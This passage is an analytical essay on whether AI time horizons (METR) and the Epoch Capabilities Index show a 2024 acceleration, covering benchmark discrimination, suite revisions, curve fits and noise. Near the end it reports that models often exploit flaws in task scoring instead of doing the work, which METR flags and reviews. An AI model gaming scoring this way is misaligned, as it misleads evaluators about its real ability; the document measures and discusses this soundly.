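The model behind the ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination and adjusts for it, so high discrimination doesn't automatically inflate the index. The same rise in score counts as a smaller gain in capability on a benchmark with higher discrimination. But the adjustment may be too small, because Epoch AI's fit uses regularization, a penalty that pulls extreme estimates towards zero. When Lewis switched it off, the newer benchmarks had about twice the discrimination of the older ones instead of 1.5 times. As a rough upper estimate, that would shrink recent gains by a quarter relative to earlier ones and reduce the speed-up from 1.85 times to about 1.4 times.

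If Lewis is right about both measures, their agreement on a 2024 speed-up is weak evidence for it, because for both, analysts began measuring reasoning models with tasks that suit them. A reader who replied to Lewis cited the close correlation between the ECI and METR's horizons as partial validation, and Lewis agreed. But two scales can rank models in the same order and still distort the gaps between them in the same way.

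A change in the mix of benchmarks could have made the index more relevant to its users, if multi-step reasoning matters more for the work people now want from AI than the skills that older benchmarks tested. The index's growth rates before and after 2024 would still not be comparable.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian measured directly how difficulty changes with task length. They replaced METR's straight line from the logarithm of human time to difficulty with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 models:

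log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the model's ability, t is the human time in minutes and β is a slope shared by all models and tasks. At the 50% horizon h, the left side is zero, so

f(log₂ h) = α/β

The shared-slope version of METR's method is the special case f(x) = x. A fuller version of their model also gives each task its own difficulty, which f predicts only on average, and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. An AI model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent.

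They tested both versions on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Both scored better on average than the straight-line method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

The human times may partly explain why the fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If people spend much of a short HCAST task reading instructions, the difference in time between a 5-minute task and a 15-minute one may be a poor measure of the difference in difficulty. However, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss saw little curvature in the relationship and considered a straight line reasonable.

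Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling in a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, and that ability rises by one unit every 196 days. The stretch covers 3.9 doublings, so crossing it takes 0.98 units of ability, or 191 days, compared with 766 days if difficulty rose at the usual rate. The horizon doubles every 49 days during the crossing, then returns to doubling every 196 days. From then on, it is about 7.6 times as long as it would otherwise have been. A flat stretch therefore raises the level of the horizon trend without permanently changing its slope.

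GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first record-setting model in this range. The record moved above this range in December 2024 with o1, whose horizon Kwa and colleagues give as 39 minutes. Every proposed date for the break falls between those two releases. In a flat stretch, a small error in estimated ability becomes a large error in the horizon, so the horizons on either side of the break are unusually unreliable as measures of time, and the date of any break is less certain.

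A flat stretch would make growth fastest inside it. METR's record horizons show a different pattern.

| Record horizon | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 222 days |
| 3.5 minutes to 1 hour | GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days |
| 1 hour to 12 hours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 days |

Each row depends on two models, and GPT-2's figure comes from the older suite. Still, the fastest growth came above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost in a straight line. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, the last doubling time would be 134 days, well below 222. The flat stretch could help explain a short burst in 2024, but not growth that stayed fast for more than a year afterwards.

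### Ability scores without the conversion to time

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They used no release dates in their fit, so the growth comes from the results themselves.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, the α in the equation above, without converting ability into time. After they rescaled the estimates to match METR's units, the two series were almost identical. For record-setting models, the ability estimates explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. These estimates follow METR's series more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do.

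The likely reason is that the straight-line method doesn't follow the flat stretch, because it uses a model's results on every task and most tasks lie outside that stretch. METR's chart therefore behaves more like a chart of ability on these tasks than of time. This weakens the idea that the flat stretch produced the 2024 break, because the stretch would distort horizons only if the method converted ability into time correctly.

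The close match also limits how much of the bend could disappear. The logarithms of record horizons since GPT-2 have a standard deviation of about 4 doublings, so the unexplained 0.4% corresponds to a typical gap of about a quarter of a doubling:

4.2 × √0.004 ≈ 0.27

If the doubling time fell from 196 to 89 days in early 2024, record horizons would differ from the best single straight line by about one doubling on average. Ability scores that followed that line would differ from METR's horizons by about the same amount, roughly four times the gap that Nguyen and Fithian found. Most of a break that large must therefore also be present in the ability scores. The evidence is weaker for the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI reported, which would make horizons differ from the line by only about a third of a doubling. Most of a bend that small could be missing from the ability scores, and they would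 still match the horizons closely.

The ability scores do not resolve the objection about the boundary between SWAA and HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian's model uses one slope, β, for every task, so it assumes that both task sets discriminate equally well between stronger and weaker models. If they don't, the ability scores and METR's horizons would both be distorted, and the two series would still agree.

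### Trends without the short tasks

Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to HCAST and RE-Bench alone, using models released from 2023 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full suite from 2019 to 2025. Lewis cites the steeper trend as evidence that HCAST separates models more sharply. But the two fits cover different periods, so the faster rate could equally reflect faster progress since 2023. The difference is within the margin of error. It is also only 20%, so even if the task suite caused all of it, that would explain about half of a 40% speed-up.

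METR's estimate of a doubling time of about three months from the 2024 models alone gives some support to a break, because it also came from these longer tasks, without SWAA. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), published under a pseudonym, similarly found that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the exponential trend in METR's horizons.

SWE-bench Verified, which also excludes SWAA, gives a doubling time of 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's full suite when Kwa and colleagues used models from 2024. The 70-day figure can't establish a break because the data begin in late 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. METR's checks give a rough idea of how much the low times assigned to easy bugs inflate the rate. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to bugs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, but people needed 32.9 minutes on average. For bugs labelled 1 to 4 hours, it assigned 120 minutes,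 close to the 131.6 minutes that people took.

The first and second labels are 4.9 doublings apart, but the measured times are only 2 doublings apart. If the whole trend had the same error, the doubling time would be about 170 days instead of 70. The correction is rough because it relies on only six bugs, but it shows how task labels can create most of an apparent speed-up.

Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on the coding benchmark WeirdML is also consistent with both views. Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough control because it is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so its trend involves no switch from older to newer tests. Supporters of a break can instead attribute the lack of acceleration to WeirdML's short record before reasoning models. Lewis also tentatively suggests that Epoch AI's mathematics index shows a smaller bend than the ECI because the mathematics benchmarks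 differ less in discrimination.

### The refit that would settle the question

Nobody has published a fit that lets SWAA and HCAST discriminate differently and then tests the resulting abilities for a break. The obvious way to do it is to give each set its own slope:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a (θ − d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a takes one value for SWAA and another for HCAST. The analyst would then fit θ over time twice, first with one line and then with two. If the later of the two lines were no longer steeper than the earlier one, the switch from SWAA to HCAST tasks would explain the break.

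The existing results are barely enough for this fit. Comparing the two slopes requires models that pass some tasks and fail others in both sets, and almost none of the models above do. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, while GPT-4 passed 98% and 23%. The estimated ratio of the slopes would therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

A more reliable test is to drop SWAA and refit the revised suite from GPT-4 onwards, with a separate difficulty and discrimination for every task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) links to public data for both versions of the suite, so outsiders could run this test. If growth still sped up during 2024, the join between SWAA and the other tasks could not be the cause. If the trend were straight, the case for a break would depend on slower growth before 2023, which only the SWAA tasks can measure. But very few record-setting models were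 released between GPT-4 and early 2024, so finding a straight trend would be less conclusive than finding a speed-up.

New tasks that take people between 30 seconds and 4 minutes would help most with the earlier period. Models around the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should pass some and fail others, which would link the two sets. The equivalent test for the ECI would be to run models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of benchmarks, with the same balance of recall and reasoning throughout.

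## How revisions to METR's measurement change the doubling times

METR changed its measurement twice in early 2026, and both changes show how much the doubling times depend on the tasks and statistics, even for the same AI models. In January it replaced its first task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. In March it corrected an error in how it fitted the success curves, and Barry then tested a range of other modelling choices. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so a revision affects the evidence for a break only if it shifts the horizons of old and new models by different factors.

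### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the tasks it removed or updated had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, stayed the same.

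The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and uses estimates for the rest.

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

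| Period | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) | Increase in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | None |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 26% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 23% |

The 131-day figure is inside the TH1 interval, but that doesn't mean the change was due to chance. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 keeps 155 of the 170 original tasks, some in updated form. Because the suites overlap, a gap of this size is harder to dismiss as noise, and any agreement between them is weaker confirmation.

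METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the doubling time depends partly on which tasks happened to be ready.

### Older models fell and newer ones rose

METR published horizons on both suites for these seven models:

| Model | Release | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
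|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's two trends since 2023 use slightly different sets of models, which could have caused part of the change in doubling time. The seven models in the table have both TH1 and TH1.1 values. A least-squares line through their TH1 values gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through their TH1.1 values gives 138 days. This 21% drop matches the one in METR's own figures, so the change comes from the measurements and not from the choice of models.

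About three quarters of the extra steepness in the TH1.1 trend comes from lower scores for the two GPT-4 versions, which were already two or three years old. Changing only those two scores to their TH1.1 values shortens the doubling time from 174 to 146 days, while changing only the scores of the five newer models shortens it to 163 days.

A lower estimate for GPT-4o similarly steepens the trend since 2024. Its horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software and about 5 minutes after both changed. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days on TH1 and every 93 days on TH1.1.

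The new software accounts for some of this. When METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These changes alone would shorten the doubling time between the two models from 113 to 102 days. But on the new tasks, METR found very similar horizons in both systems for the three models it compared. It attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The software can't account for the 35% fall in the original GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

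METR's revision of its task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 steepened the trend since 2023 and the trend since 2024 by nearly the same proportion. Growth since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as growth since 2023 on TH1, and 1.48 times as fast on TH1.1. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated the update as confirmation that growth had sped up in 2024, but the speed-up within those years is no larger on TH1.1. The revision did increase the contrast with the long-run trend. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as the average since 2019 on TH1, and 2.2 times as fast on TH1.1.

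### Why the long-run figure did not change

The doubling time for the full series stayed at 196 days. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their TH1 horizons with the TH1.1 horizons of later models. Both fits therefore have the same three points at the early end of the line, which limited how much the doubling time could change.

The later changes could hardly affect the slope of the trend line either. GPT-4 is near the middle of the series when the models are weighted by date, and lowering a point there has little effect on the slope. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, which is only about 0.6 of a doubling in a series that covers about 13. Lower values in the middle and higher values at the end curve the trend more than they change its slope, and METR did find that the new fit was slightly less linear.

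The older models might well have scored lower too. If the estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had each fallen by 35%, as the original GPT-4's did, the long-run doubling time would be about 185 days, by a rough calculation from the models' release dates. The trend would then be steeper overall and less bent. Checking this would require adapting the scaffold for those models and running the new suite on them.

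When METR first published the trend, it reported that the results did not seem especially sensitive to the choice of tasks, models or methods. According to *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, it based this on 10,000 random perturbations of the data, made to see how much the projected date of a one-month horizon would move. The revision doesn't contradict that claim about the long-run trend, but it shows that trends fitted to only two or three years of data are less robust.

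### The March 2026 correction

The second revision concerned regularisation, which here meant a penalty on steep success curves. Instead of choosing the curve that best fitted each model's results, METR's software had been maximising

C × L − β²

where L is the weighted log-likelihood (a measure of how well the curve fits), β is the slope of the success curve and C was set to 10. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. METR raised C to 100,000 on 3 March 2026, which makes the penalty negligible.

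A curve that is too shallow overstates the horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak model passes 20%. With β = 1, the strong model's 50% horizon is 4 hours and the weak model's is 15 minutes. If β drops to 0.8 and the curves still match those success rates, the horizons become 5.7 hours and 10.6 minutes, so the ratio between them rises from 16 to 32. Because strong models tend to be newer, the error made growth look faster than it was.

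The real effect was much smaller than in this example. Correcting the error lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons doubled 8.6 times between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so removing a third of a doubling lengthens the doubling time from 89 to about 92 days.

According to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, METR's corrected results file gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. The January figures were 196 and 131 days. The file also includes models that METR added after January, so the differences don't isolate the effect of the correction. Together, the correction and the added models barely changed the doubling time since 2023.

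### Choices that affect all models and choices that affect the newest

Some choices in the method mostly change the level of the trend. Kwa, writing for METR, estimated that taking the arithmetic mean of people's completion times instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer on average. Hiring faster engineers would make measured task lengths shorter. If the percentage change is similar for short and long tasks, the doubling time stays the same.

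The choices that Barry tested mostly affect the newest models. Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on how quickly such a model's success rate falls beyond its horizon. Its estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success-rate curve.

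#### The shape of the success curve

A few failures on very short tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon under METR's logistic curve, so Barry tried alternatives that are less sensitive to them. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that approach certainty more slowly, some minimised squared errors, and others assumed no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and generally changed those of older models less, which flattens the recent end of the trend.

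Barry tested each method by leaving out a family of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. One of the simplest methods, which uses one slope β for all AI models instead of a separate one for each, gave the most accurate predictions on both measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a wider set of accuracy measures, and the common-slope method beat METR's on 11 of 12.

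A common slope lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 30%, to about 8 hours 20 minutes (derived from Barry's noise-adjusted figures, described below). A common slope also gives the 50% and 80% horizons the same doubling time, so a bend in one must also appear in the other.

A separate refit suggests that the choice of curve can affect the trend since 2024 more than Barry's results imply. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, used isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate doesn't increase as tasks get longer. For 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days with this method and every 121 days with the logistic curve. Gulyas did not report a doubling time for the period since 2024, but calculated from the published horizons, it is 117 days for all 16 models released from 2024 onwards,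 or 123 days for record-setting models alone.

Isotonic regression gives a slower rate because it raises the early horizons and lowers the late ones. It puts GPT-4o's horizon at 8.5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about 5, and GPT-5's at 1.8 hours, compared with METR's January estimate of 3.6. In the same published values, the 80% horizon has doubled every 88 days since 2024, so the fast growth remains at that success rate. The method's 50% horizons can jump when the results on a few tasks change, although Gulyas reduced this by taking the median over many resamples.

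#### Public and private tasks

About 15% of TH1.1 is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Developers could in principle have trained on these tasks, so Barry refitted the horizons using only the private ones. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

RE-Bench caused almost all of that fall. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded at a task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed, training a small chatbot with reinforcement learning. The success rate also rose from 25% to 100% on a second RE-Bench task, from 25% to 86% on a third and from 50% to 100% on a fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspected that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, and that the fall shows how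 much a few tasks can change one horizon.

This choice affects the last point of a series much more than the rest, so it affects any trend that ends with Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't affect METR's 89-day figure from January, which came out before that model.

#### Noise in the human times

The human times are rough. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates for untimed tasks within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so models that solve them appear to have longer horizons than they do.

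To measure the effect, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It adds noise to the task lengths, refits the horizons many times, and records how much they grow as the noise increases. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon without any noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it affects only the end of the trend.

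The size of this correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It also depends on the curve used. With a common slope for all models, the adjustment lowers the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The estimates from the two curves differ by about three and a half hours before the adjustment and are nearly equal after it, which suggests that the common slope and the adjustment partly correct the same problem.

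A simpler check caps every task's length at eight hours. This lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and older ones by less. Some horizons still exceed eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain all of the recent growth. The cap doesn't correct inflated times for shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task that METR recorded as six hours.

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, pointed out that, apart from random noise, METR's time estimates for long tasks could be systematically too high or too low, which could lead METR to misjudge how much growth accelerated in 2025. Barry, in a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, was surprised that critics had paid so little attention to tasks whose human times were only estimated. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether agents' risk of failure rises as a task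 goes on, and found that the answer on TH1.1 depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

METR's estimates could also be wrong in the other direction. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. Kwa noted that treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer would increase the measured lengths. If people fail long tasks more often than short ones, this change would raise the newest models' horizons most and make recent growth look even faster.

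### The range for the doubling time since 2024

METR's January 2026 update gave one doubling time since 2024 for each suite. The effect of the other choices can be approximated by changing the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and leaving the level at the start of 2024 fixed. The release came 766 days into the period, and the March correction leaves about 8.32 doublings up to that point. If another choice changes the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to h, the doubling time becomes

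766 / (8.32 − log₂(11 h 59 min / h)) days.

This probably overstates the effect of choices that change only one model, because a line fitted to many models would move less.

| Measurement | Doubling time since 2024 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, January 2026 | 89 days | METR |
| TH1 | 109 days | METR |
| TH1.1 with the March correction | 92 days | Arithmetic |
| Corrected, tasks capped at eight hours | 95 days | Arithmetic |
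| Corrected, common slope | 98 days | Arithmetic |
| Corrected, adjusted for noise | 100 days | Arithmetic |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 101 days | Arithmetic |
| Corrected, private tasks and adjusted for noise | 107 days | Arithmetic |
| Isotonic regression, all models | 117 days | Arithmetic from Gulyas's horizons |
| Isotonic regression, record-setting models | 123 days | Arithmetic from Gulyas's horizons |

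The defensible doubling times therefore range from about 89 to 123 days, with METR's current suite and original fit at the fast end. Even 123 days is well below 162 days, the lower limit of METR's interval for the long-run doubling time. Growth since 2024 is 1.6 to 2.2 times the long-run rate, so these choices affect the size of the speed-up far more than whether the data show one.

The range covers differences in method but not chance variation from having so few models and tasks. The January update gave no interval for the period since 2024, and even for the longer period since 2023, its TH1.1 interval runs from 107 to 161 days. The table also keeps METR's treatment of runs in which a model cheated, which matters more for later models.

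## Whether later models landed on the slower or the faster horizon trend

In March 2025, METR's data supported two growth rates. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster range to METR's original report. Models released after March 2025 can be used to test both rates because neither estimate was based on them.

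The 89-day doubling time that METR published in January 2026 can be tested only against models released after November 2025, because METR fitted it to models released up to then. A fitted line passes close to the points it was fitted to whether or not it predicts later ones.

### Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The simplest test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised suite. A model released T days later should have a horizon of

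60 × 2^(T/212) minutes if horizons double every seven months, and
60 × 2^(T/122) minutes if they double every four months.

| Model | Days later | Seven-month rate | Four-month rate | Measured, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 103 | 152 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 | 283 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 186 | 428 | 719 |

All three models did better than either rate predicted. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the seven-month prediction is below METR's interval and the four-month prediction is inside it. The intervals treat the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. On a log scale, the two lower bounds would fall to about 106 and 154 minutes, still just above the seven-month predictions.

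The starting point is a bigger problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon were 106 minutes, the seven-month rate would predict 181 minutes for GPT-5 and 259 for Claude Opus 4.5, both well inside those models' measured intervals.

The table also mixes two versions of the data, because only the value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction. METR's original estimate for that model, about 14.5 hours (870 minutes), is the right figure to compare with the other values.

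### Starting from the fitted lines

A test that starts from trend lines depends less on any single model. METR's original suite is best for this test because it has values for models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

The slower trend is a least-squares line through eight models (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). It doubles every 210 days, almost exactly the rate Kwa and colleagues found, and is at 41 minutes on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model's measured horizon on this suite was 56 minutes, so the simple test started the slower trend too high. The faster trend doubles every 122 days and passes through the average of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which puts it at 55 minutes on the same day.

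The next table extends both lines to the five models in METR's list that set a record on the original suite after March 2025. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Release | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 48 | 73 | 94 (48 to 165) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 63 | 118 | 109 (48 to 235) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70 | 139 | 138 (68 to 281) |
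| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 98 | 250 | 173 (81 to 411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100 | 257 | 289 (110 to 1,268) |

The four-month line is much closer to the later models' horizons. Its typical error is about 0.3 doublings, or 23%, and it is too high about as often as too low. The seven-month line is too low every time, typically by a factor of two. But the individual models' intervals are so wide that only Claude Opus 4.5's clearly excludes the seven-month line.

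A line fitted to these five models alone has a doubling time of 164 days, about midway between those of the two trends. Without Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 238 days, longer than the old trend's. The results up to mid-November 2025 therefore also fitted a one-time jump in task horizons around the time of o3, followed by growth at the old rate, which would put later models above the old line without faster growth.

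Claude Opus 4.6 makes that reading harder to defend, but METR measured it only on the revised suite. On that suite, a line through o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 doubles every 158 days, and adding Claude Opus 4.6 at its uncorrected 14.5 hours shortens the doubling time to 112 days. The old line also does much worse on this suite, where METR's estimates for the GPT-4 generation are lower. When fitted to seven models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with original-suite values for the three oldest, the old line reaches only 68 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

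### Errors that the models share

Five models above a line are five separate pieces of evidence only if luck affected each one independently. If each had a 1 in 40 chance of landing that far above the line by luck, the chance of three doing so would be 1 in 64,000 if their luck was independent, but still 1 in 40 if the same piece of luck lifted all three.

METR's results for different models are only partly independent, because every model attempts the same tasks. The 228 tasks in the revised suite belong to only 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian note that results within a family are correlated. METR therefore gives less weight to tasks from large families. If several of the long tasks happen to suit current models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 will all score too high.

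Shared errors don't distort the growth trend if they change every horizon by about the same factor. ErnestScribbler's treatment of failed human attempts comes close to this, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. Only an error that differs between tasks of about an hour and tasks of many hours can create false growth. Such an error is possible because METR has measured human times for few of its longest tasks, and neither the intervals nor the number of models protects against it.

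### Claude Opus 4.6 against the 89-day rate

Since its January 2026 fit, METR has measured several newer models on the revised suite, including GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Horizon trends follow record-setting models, so I compare the trends with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026. Anthropic released it 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 406 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, 484 minutes if they doubled every four months, and 565 minutes if they doubled every 89 days.

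The uncorrected measurement of 870 minutes is above all three predictions and closest to the 89-day one. But the fastest and slowest predictions differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in either model's horizon, so two and a half months was too short to tell the rates apart.

### The conjecture that growth slowed after o3

Several forum commenters argued that the fast growth had already ended with o3 in April 2025. On the original suite, the 50% horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, a doubling every 247 days. At that rate, the horizon would have reached eight hours in about November 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

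Measuring from o3 also tends to make growth look slow, because o3 was above both trend lines. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon on the same suite doubled every 137 days.

The evidence for the conjecture was stronger at 80% reliability. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* described the 80% chart as showing stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement while developers expanded reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The table compares METR's 80% horizons, in minutes, with both rates extended from o3. The o3 and GPT-5 values come from the original suite, and the later ones come from the revised suite. The source for the o3 and GPT-5 values is tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which took them from METR's report on GPT-5.

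| Model | Date | 80% horizon | Seven-month rate from o3 | Four-month rate from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42 | 41 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 63 | 52 | 107 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 8 May 2026 | About 240 | 71 | 180 |

For almost ten months, the 80% horizon followed the seven-month rate closely, while the 50% horizon grew much faster. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 14 for Claude Opus 4.6. A few failures on easy tasks can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon in this way, and according to a commenter, METR staff thought noise had inflated the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models. The 80% series was arguably the better guide at the time, and it supported the slower rate.

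Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then broke the pattern. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the model's 80% horizon off METR's chart as about four hours. The table uses the date METR added the model to its chart. This is the latest the model could have become available, so it gives the highest prediction at the seven-month rate. The measured value is still more than three times that prediction. The change of suite doesn't explain the gap either. If o3's 80% horizon rose by 29% on the revised suite, as its 50% horizon did, the seven-month rate would predict only about 92 minutes.

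A commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario whose accelerating curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached almost ten times GPT-5's horizon within nine months of GPT-5's release. One model isn't enough to show whether the growth rate had risen or horizons had made a one-time jump.

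### Where METR's revised suite runs out

METR gives Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the day METR added the model gives 4.2 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 12 hours if it doubles every four, both below METR's lower limit. Reaching 16 hours by that day required the horizon to double at least every 110 days. Doubling every 89 days would give 30 hours, which METR could neither confirm nor rule out with its task suite.

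The revised suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In many tasks a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier, that is no growth, a sixfold increase or a 22-fold increase, so the GPT-5.6 Sol result can't be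 used to test any growth rate.

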